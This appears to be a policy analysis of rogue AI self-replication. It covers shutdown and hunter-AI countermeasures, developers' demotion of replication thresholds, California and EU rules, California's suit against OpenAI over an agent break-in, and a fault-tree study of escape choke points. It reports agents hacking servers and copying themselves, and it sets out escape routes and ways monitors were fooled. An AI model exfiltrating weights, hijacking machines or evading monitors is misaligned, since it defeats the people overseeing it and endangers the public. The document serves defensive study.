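Vermeer thinks the second method may be the most practical, because nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points, along with important groups of cables, could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. All three methods would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power stations and factories, and the harm would grow each day the shutdown lasted.

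Another weakness of shutting down the internet is that, in the growth model, even a perfect shutdown would reduce b to zero without removing any existing copies. If defenders kept removing half of the remaining copies every 14 days, a week without the internet would reduce the population by only 29%. With a three-day doubling time, the copies would make up that loss about two days after the connection returned. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet, so d would probably fall too.

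AI tools would do less damage, and Vermeer considers them relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread by itself and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the model, this lowers K, the number of machines available. The other kind, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies, which raises d. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather stolen machines. But a tool with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might itself escape human control, and tight restrictions might prevent it from winning.

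In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was much simpler than a program that could hunt down rogue AI copies, but it still produced so much traffic that it clogged the networks it was apparently meant to help.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Where people know which machines the copies are on, these measures would probably stop them with far less harm, but many would need the cooperation of other governments and companies, which Vermeer wants countries to arrange before a crisis. Governments would also have to agree on what was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of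 their main needs was to establish who was responsible. An ally might readily disconnect a data centre to stop an AI that nobody controls, but would have more to consider if another state was behind the attack.

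## How have companies and governments used replication in their rules?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI included replication in their safety policies. In these voluntary policies, a developer names abilities it considers dangerous and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt to development, if a model turns out to have them. By the end of February 2026, neither policy required stronger safeguards just because a model could replicate. Less than three months later, Air and colleagues published their test in which an AI broke into a server and left a working copy of itself there.

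### Replication as a red line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, in September 2023. According to Air and colleagues, it originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic later adopted for Claude Opus 4.

A company needs a test to apply a rule like this. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the policy's second version, quotes a warning threshold from one of Anthropic's evaluation reports. A model crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. It had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once to pass, so three successes in 50 attempts, one on each of three tasks, could be enough to cross the threshold.

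That alarm is suitably cautious, but these five tasks were not the ones the policy used to define replication. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public history of the policy that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with tests it believed were stronger, although one reading of the policy would have required it to amend the text as well (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI followed in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded four kinds of risk from low to critical, and one of the four was "model autonomy". A model reached the critical level if it could do any one of three things:

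- survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction;
- exfiltrate itself past the security in place at the time;
- carry out AI research with no human help.

OpenAI included the first two because it thought such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The company would stop developing any model that still scored critical after safeguards, including one that could complete the chain. A model that could manage only the stage of acquiring resources, for example by renting a cloud server or finishing a freelance job, scored medium, and OpenAI could release it.

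Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a similar threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware.

### How replication lost its rank

Anthropic reduced the role of replication in its policy in two steps. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the model would not automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's notes on the three later updates, up to version 3.3 in May, don't mention bringing it back.

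The 2024 rewrite changed the policy's security goals as well as the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the old policy aimed for "containment", which included stopping a model from exfiltrating itself, while the new one covered only security against theft. According to the critique, the new policy said nothing about self-exfiltration apart from a remark in brackets that autonomous replication might deserve attention.

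Anthropic put more weight on AI's ability to do AI research. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic returned to self-exfiltration in its risk reports, where it argues case by case that a model is unlikely to attempt it or get away with it. This gives Anthropic more room for judgement, because an argument can't contradict the company's policy the way a test score can.

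The old trigger would now make little difference for Anthropic's largest models, because they already have ASL-3 protection. It could still matter for small models without that protection, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, which OpenAI measures whenever it releases a significantly new model and prepares safeguards for in advance. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but which have no threshold that would delay a release.

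OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for that level of scrutiny, although they might qualify later. The only response it lists for replication is to make it a tracked category, and it gives no date or test result that would require this.

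Google DeepMind dropped its replication threshold in February 2025, but kept its thresholds for AI research and added some for models that might deceive their developers. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Some developers still test for replication. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, tests whether agents copy themselves during ordinary work. These tests compare models from many companies, though, so they are closer to AISI's research than to a pre-release check.

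### Was it right to demote replication?

Copying software harms nobody by itself, so anyone who sets a threshold for replication has to say what the copies would do next. If they attack computer networks, OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds apply. Its other tracked categories cover help with biological or chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's definition of replication excludes harms that depend on any of these tracked abilities. This leaves harms such as fraud, which would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to count as severe. It is reasonable to doubt that such a narrow category deserves its own threshold.

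By OpenAI's measures, hacking ability also reached a critical level first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had suspected this since 7 August and had required monitoring since then whenever Astra ran with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes other changes that followed this finding and the Hugging Face break-in. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

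All of these measures would make an escape harder, and none depended on a replication threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, Nolan (2026) reported that some outside experts thought the models behind the July break-in might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a halt.

Another argument for demoting replication is that general autonomy is a better measure. A model that can work alone for days on unfamiliar tasks can probably learn to rent a server, but a high score on renting servers is weak evidence of other abilities. METR's move to measuring time horizons fits this argument.

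Critics mainly object that OpenAI's reasoning leaves it exposed to threats it hasn't thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argues that it isn't enough for a company to defend against only the attacks it can describe in detail, and considers this approach especially hopeless for autonomous replication. An immature threat model means nobody understands the danger well, which could be a reason for more caution. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another review of the change, calls the research categories a welcome addition.

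OpenAI's definitions also leave a gap, because a model that spread only through badly defended machines could meet neither the high cybersecurity threshold nor the definition of replication. The cybersecurity threshold requires a model to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or to automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Palisade's targets were far easier, so Qwen3.6-27B could break into one and copy itself there without necessarily reaching that threshold. A strict reading would also exclude it from the replication category because it got in by hacking. OpenAI could reply that a model limited to badly defended machines wouldn't do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, which is probably true of the small models that have done this so far.

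Rapid progress is a stronger reason to keep testing, because a company that doesn't measure replication before each release could easily miss a jump like the one Palisade found between generations of Claude. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, so a large developer clearly has the resources to run similar tests on every major model.

The 2026 results make it hard to justify leaving replication out of routine testing. They do not show that replication should again stop a release automatically, because the agents had a lot of help and their targets were easy. A developer could publish a replication score for every major model without committing to act at a particular score. OpenAI could do this when it revises its framework, as it said in August 2026 it would.

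### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules for developers of the most capable models that address loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence for governments but has no legal force, discusses replication as a way for an AI to persist.

| Document | Who has to follow it | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
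| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (safety and security chapter) | Providers of models with "systemic risk" that choose to sign | Assess and reduce four kinds of risk, including loss of control; protect weights; report serious incidents | Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's duties bind providers either way |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody | Nothing | None |

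Both sets of rules mainly require a developer to have a plan for serious risks and to carry it out, and neither forbids building a model that can replicate.

The California act counts an AI that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to test for replication from its framework, but it would have to explain why in public. This requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

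California and the EU have very different rules for reporting a theft of weights. In California, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A theft that hurt nobody would not meet that definition. An AI that took its own weights might still trigger a report, because a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU code have to report a serious security breach within five days, which expressly includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights. The EU rule is much more useful for limiting the spread of a stolen model, since people may still be able to find the first copies.

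The EU code also names self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document in METR's collection, has the same list. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California act and the EU code. The framework defines loss of control in almost the same words but leaves out self-replication.

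OpenAI's document does later include a related ability. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is a demanding version of AISI's resources and persistence branches. OpenAI's voluntary framework has no threshold for it, so the law has brought part of the replication chain back into the company's rules. This part is not very firm, because OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

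The document also says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but the company judges what is acceptable. A model would have to outperform the leading human experts on most complex projects to fit the general description of the highest tier. The models that copied themselves in the 2026 tests were far less capable than that, so a weak but persistent replicator might not count as a serious loss of control under OpenAI's legal framework.

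### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that long predate modern AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which interferes with the rights of a whole community.

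Bonta says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, and the state's argument doesn't depend on whether the agents had goals of their own. The early warnings OpenAI had in May and June will probably be important evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments.

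These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the way the state has presented them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other companies have the same problem, the suit may seem unfair, but the break-in also looks more foreseeable.

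How often AI companies lose control of their agents is disputed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Such an incident can be much less serious than an escape, so the total is of little use for judging how close any agent came to escaping. If the figures are right, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's disclosures knew of only about a third of the incidents.

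The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. An order about testing would probably do more to prevent another break-in than a small fine.

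OpenAI would have trouble blaming the agents, because another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state still has to prove its case, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

A full escape would be harder to litigate. In July, OpenAI launched the agents and ran them on its own machines, so the state knew whom to sue, and OpenAI can carry out a judge's orders. If someone downloaded an open-weight model and it spread to thousands of television boxes, a court would have to decide how to divide blame among the developer that published the weights, the person who started the first copy, and the manufacturer that sold insecure boxes. An order against any of them might bring compensation or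 prevent a repeat, but the copies would keep running until somebody removed them.

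## Which stages are real choke points?

A judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests agents because OpenAI runs them. Several stages of an escape have no operator a judge could order to make changes, which matters to engineers as much as to lawyers.

### Path sets

Fault-tree analysis gives an exact way to work out what defenders have to prevent. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, defines a cut set as a set of basic events (those at the bottom of the tree) that together guarantee the unwanted event. Defenders need a path set, which is a set of events such that if none of them occurs, the unwanted event can't happen. A path set is minimal if dropping any member would break that guarantee.

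To find the path sets, an engineer changes every AND gate to an OR gate and vice versa, and replaces each event with its opposite. The cut sets of this new tree are the path sets of the old one. In the earlier doorbell example, a visitor goes unheard only if the bell fails AND nobody hears the knocker. After the swap, the household hears the visitor if the bell works OR somebody hears the knocker.

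A choke point is then a path set with a single member that defenders can in fact prevent.

A full escape, reduced to its main stages, needs all three of these:

- weights obtained: the AI exfiltrates them, OR people steal them, OR the developer publishes them;
- computers obtained: the AI rents them, OR it hijacks them, OR people supply them;
- copies outlast removal.

Choosing one way to meet each requirement gives 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 minimal cut sets, or nine kinds of escape. One is an open-weight model that hijacks computers and spreads faster than people remove it. Swapping the gates gives only three minimal path sets:

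- no exfiltration, no theft and no publication;
- no renting, no hijacking and no supply by people;
- no copies that outlast removal.

Removal looks like the choke point only because the tree stops there, which leaves its path set with one member. Copies can survive removal on company servers, on household devices, or in a country that refuses to help, so one more level of detail would give the path set many members. Any stage can pass the first half of the test if the tree is coarse enough. "Prevent the escape" is also a one-member path set, but it is useless as advice. Whether a stage is a real choke point therefore depends mostly on the second half of the test, which requires that some identifiable organisation be able to do the preventing.

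### The answer depends on which AI

As an invented example, suppose a closed model has a 4% chance of exfiltrating its weights in a given year, and human thieves have an independent 4% chance of stealing them. The chance that the weights get out is then about 7.8%. Blocking the AI completely cuts this to 4%. The real reduction would probably be larger, because outbound limits and two-person approval also hinder human thieves. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so these measures make no difference to whether they get out.

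| Which AI | What it still needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed frontier model | Weights, computers, survival | Its developer, by preventing exfiltration and theft |
| An open-weight model, or a closed one that has leaked | Computers, survival | No single organisation |
| An agent that runs on a company's model and carries no weights | A server, inference, survival | The company that provides the model, until the agent can switch to another |
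| An agent already working inside a developer | To go unnoticed | The developer |

Only the stages in the first and last rows come close to being choke points, and each row covers one developer's models. A closed model could also set up an open-weight model on outside machines, as Claude did in Palisade's tests, without copying its own weights. Weight security therefore delays the spread of frontier ability roughly until open-weight models catch up.

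The last row doesn't belong to the tree above, because an agent inside a developer doesn't need to exfiltrate anything. Redwood Research argues that if the AIs writing a developer's software were scheming, their best strategy for causing a catastrophe would quite likely involve a rogue deployment. The access they need for their ordinary work would probably also help them start one, unless the developer had guarded against this.

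### How security researchers look for bottlenecks

Security researchers usually ask which stage of an attack takes the attacker the most effort. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for AI-assisted hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They describe a bottleneck as a stage that is significantly difficult for the attacker, which gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack.

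Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

Weaponization, the preparation of malicious code, was a bottleneck in nine cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. These figures are rough judgements from one company's staff, and a single case can change the averages substantially. Leaving out SolarWinds, for example, cuts the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

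A bottleneck in this sense can disappear. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI in hacking is that it could make historically expensive stages cheap. The next table applies their 10% rule to the average shares, under the hypothetical assumption that AI makes weaponization 90% cheaper and changes nothing else.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Share after the change |
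|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 5% |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 28% |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 26% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 14% |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 12% |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Installation | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Once weaponization is no longer a bottleneck, exploitation and delivery become bottlenecks, even though they are no harder than before. The weakest step shifted similarly between generations of Claude.

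The resources a stage takes also don't show whether every attack has to go through it. Installation took only 3% of the resources, yet an intruder who wants a lasting foothold can't skip it. Exfiltrating a frontier model's weights may take a great deal of resources, but an AI whose weights anyone can download doesn't need to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues advise organisations to decide where to spend on defence by comparing what AI can do at each phase with their existing defences, and to prioritise defending against the attack techniques that AI is likely to make cheaper. They also recommend that teams staging mock attacks imitate attackers who use AI. They would judge a defence by how far it pushes attackers' costs back up.

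They also found that testers paid much attention to exploiting software flaws and too little to evasion and persistence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, completed 40% of tasks on avoiding detection and attribution but only 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Those scores are far out of date, but replication tests still pay too little attention to evasion and persistence. No published end-to-end test has included people hunting for the copies.

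### Four criteria

How useful a stage is for stopping an escape depends on whether every route passes through it, who controls it, whether a failed attempt warns anyone, and whether its barrier will hold as models improve. The table ranks the stages from best to worst candidate for a choke point.

| Stage | On every route? | Who controls it | Warning from a failed attempt | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
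| Getting a closed frontier model's weights out | Yes, for that model's full escape | One developer and its cloud partners | Likely, if someone is watching | Physical limits and careful human approval should hold best |
| Running unnoticed inside a developer | Yes, for internal deployments | One developer | Likely, if monitoring covers the agent | Weakens if AI gets better at stealth |
| Getting inference from a company | Only for agents without weights | A few companies | The company has the records | Weakens as open-weight models improve |
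| Renting computers | No | Many companies | Little; a refusal looks like any other | Identity checks weaken; large orders stay visible |
| Outlasting removal | Yes | Everyone who owns a machine | Good on company networks, poor in homes | Unknown |
| Hijacking computers | No | Millions of owners, plus device makers | Poor in homes | Weakens unless owners patch faster |
| Getting computers from willing people | No | Police and courts, after the fact | Very little | Weakens, since an abler AI is worth more to its helpers |

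Publication is missing because it isn't an attempt that anyone can foil.

The order of the first two rows is debatable. Weights come first because their loss is irreversible, whereas a developer that finds a rogue deployment on its own machines can shut it down. But METR judged small rogue internal deployments plausible for agents that already existed in early 2026. Sourbut still listed both full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical in October 2026, so neither order is based on real cases.

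Renting is a stronger choke point than removal, even though every route includes removal. A few cloud companies can refuse an order for thousands of processors, which limits how large a rogue AI could grow by renting. No comparable group could clean up household devices. Zhou and Freeman write of a replicator on cheap devices that "there's no centralized point to shut off".

The warnings in the fourth column help only if people notice them. Anthropic's scan found its models' three attacks on real websites but missed some transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

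That incident had gone unrecognised for about seven months, although the evidence was in the company's own records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Few other organisations could search their records on that scale, and the owner of a television box has no records to search. Developers are better placed to get warnings, but in this case the warning came far too late to interrupt anything.

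### Inability, security and institutions

One way to tell why a barrier works is to ask whether it would also stop a competent team of human criminals working for the AI. If it would, it depends on security or institutions. If not, it works only because the AI is worse than those criminals at some task, and it will probably fail when the AI catches up.

Two of the obstacles in AISI's 2025 tests, identity checks and keeping agents running, stop models largely because the models lack the ability to overcome them, since criminals open accounts under false names and keep servers running for years. Realistic defences around weights, if good enough, could stop those same criminals. AISI also wrote that recent research suggested the main barriers "may relate to models' capabilities, rather than their motivations". It wanted better safeguards and early warning systems before models gained the missing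 abilities.

Monitoring inside a developer is a partial choke point. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), David Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort during his weeks at Anthropic playing a rogue AI, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. A developer can monitor an AI's written reasoning, which is the equivalent of those notes. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time, because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks.

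This barrier is partly institutional, because someone has to monitor the AI's reasoning. It also depends on the AI being unable to plan a complicated deception without writing it down, so it weakens as models get better at reasoning silently. METR's reassuring finding about the robustness of rogue deployments also depends on the agents' limitations, since METR found them poor at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries. A developer that relies on these limitations has to keep checking that they still exist.

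Security and institutions also fail, because people approve requests without reading them and on-call staff can dismiss an alert that turns out to matter. A developer can fix these faults by itself, but it can't stop other companies from training more capable models.

### When one ability defeats several barriers

Several weak barriers in a row can be less reliable than their multiplied failure probabilities suggest, because a single fault may defeat more than one. Schematex's *Fault-tree minimal cut sets* describes a system in which pumping stops only if two pumps both fail, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance of both failing is one in 10,000 if the failures are independent. If both pumps run off one power supply, a single fault can stop them together.

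For an AI, the shared fault would be an ability that gets it past every barrier. Let c be the chance that the AI has such an ability, and let each q be the chance that it gets past one barrier without it, treating those chances as independent. Then

P(all barriers fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With four barriers that each fail 10% of the time and no shared weakness, the AI gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If there is a 1% chance that one ability defeats all four, it gets through about once in 100. A fifth barrier of the same kind would hardly help, reducing the chance from 1.01% to 1.001%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the ability that defeats them all.

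One candidate choke point is skill at deceiving people, which could help an AI pass a bank's identity check, sign up with a cloud provider, get a colleague's approval for access to weights, and recruit someone with spare computers. Sourbut notes that people are often the most vulnerable point in computer systems. Another candidate is skill at finding software flaws, which threatens household devices, the servers that hold weights, and the monitoring software. The tree puts these barriers on different branches under an AND gate, which makes them look more independent than they are.

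Shared causes can also help the defender. A physical limit on outgoing data slows both an AI and a human thief, so one measure weakens two inputs to the same OR gate. The limit also works well with two-person approval, because it doesn't depend on a person's judgement or on the AI being clumsy. A second identity check adds little if it accepts the same forged document as the first.

The barriers that fail together may be minor ones. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* warns that several likely and nearly harmless events can combine to cause a grave outcome, and that such combinations are often worse for safety than the single rare disaster people tend to imagine. OpenAI's July incident, which involved an improvised message board, a dismissed alert and misused login details, fits this description quite well.

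### Where should the effort go first?

The case for securing weights first is that it can stop an attack before anything irreversible happens. A developer can do it alone, and it covers the most capable closed models, which could do the most damage after an escape. As the tree shows, it does nothing about models whose weights are already public, and little about agents that stay inside the developer's systems. It may also take years, since no leading developer could yet claim to stop the most capable states from stealing weights.

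Others would start with the risk inside AI companies. Wiblin says these companies must increasingly treat rogue AI within them as a practical security issue, and METR wants outside assessors to examine the risk periodically at every one. Verma makes a broader case for detection, arguing that although AI companies quickly tightened security after the summer's incidents, people can't contain or control what they can't see. Anthropic's overlooked January incident supports her argument. But detection alone doesn't stop an escape, so monitoring must be combined with weight security and a working off switch.

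Hardening the internet's weak devices would hinder open-weight models, which the other two approaches barely affect. It would also hinder ordinary criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no AI ever tried to spread. It is hard to say how much it would slow an AI. The machines in Zhou and Freeman's test required no log-in, so the results don't show how many infections a simple password would have prevented. The work also falls to millions of owners and to manufacturers, some of whom are dishonest.

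Anthropic's researchers also advise preparing to live with replicators. This makes sense for slow copies on poorly secured machines, which ABC News reports are the kind the researchers expect. For a frontier model on fast hardware, such preparation would be a poor substitute for prevention.

These views conflict less than they seem to because they mostly apply to different people, since a developer can't patch television boxes and an internet provider can't guard a developer's weights. It seems fairly clear that a frontier developer should start with protecting its weights and monitoring its internal systems, using barriers that don't all depend on the same weakness in the AI. Governments and device makers have more reason to begin by securing the machines that open-weight models could use.

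The real conflict is over whether to publish weights. A developer who believes that replicators are coming anyway has less reason to withhold the weights of its next model, and once those weights are public, no one else can stop a replicator at the stage of obtaining them. Preparing for weak replicators is sensible, but it is a bad reason to publish a much stronger model that could become a replicator itself.
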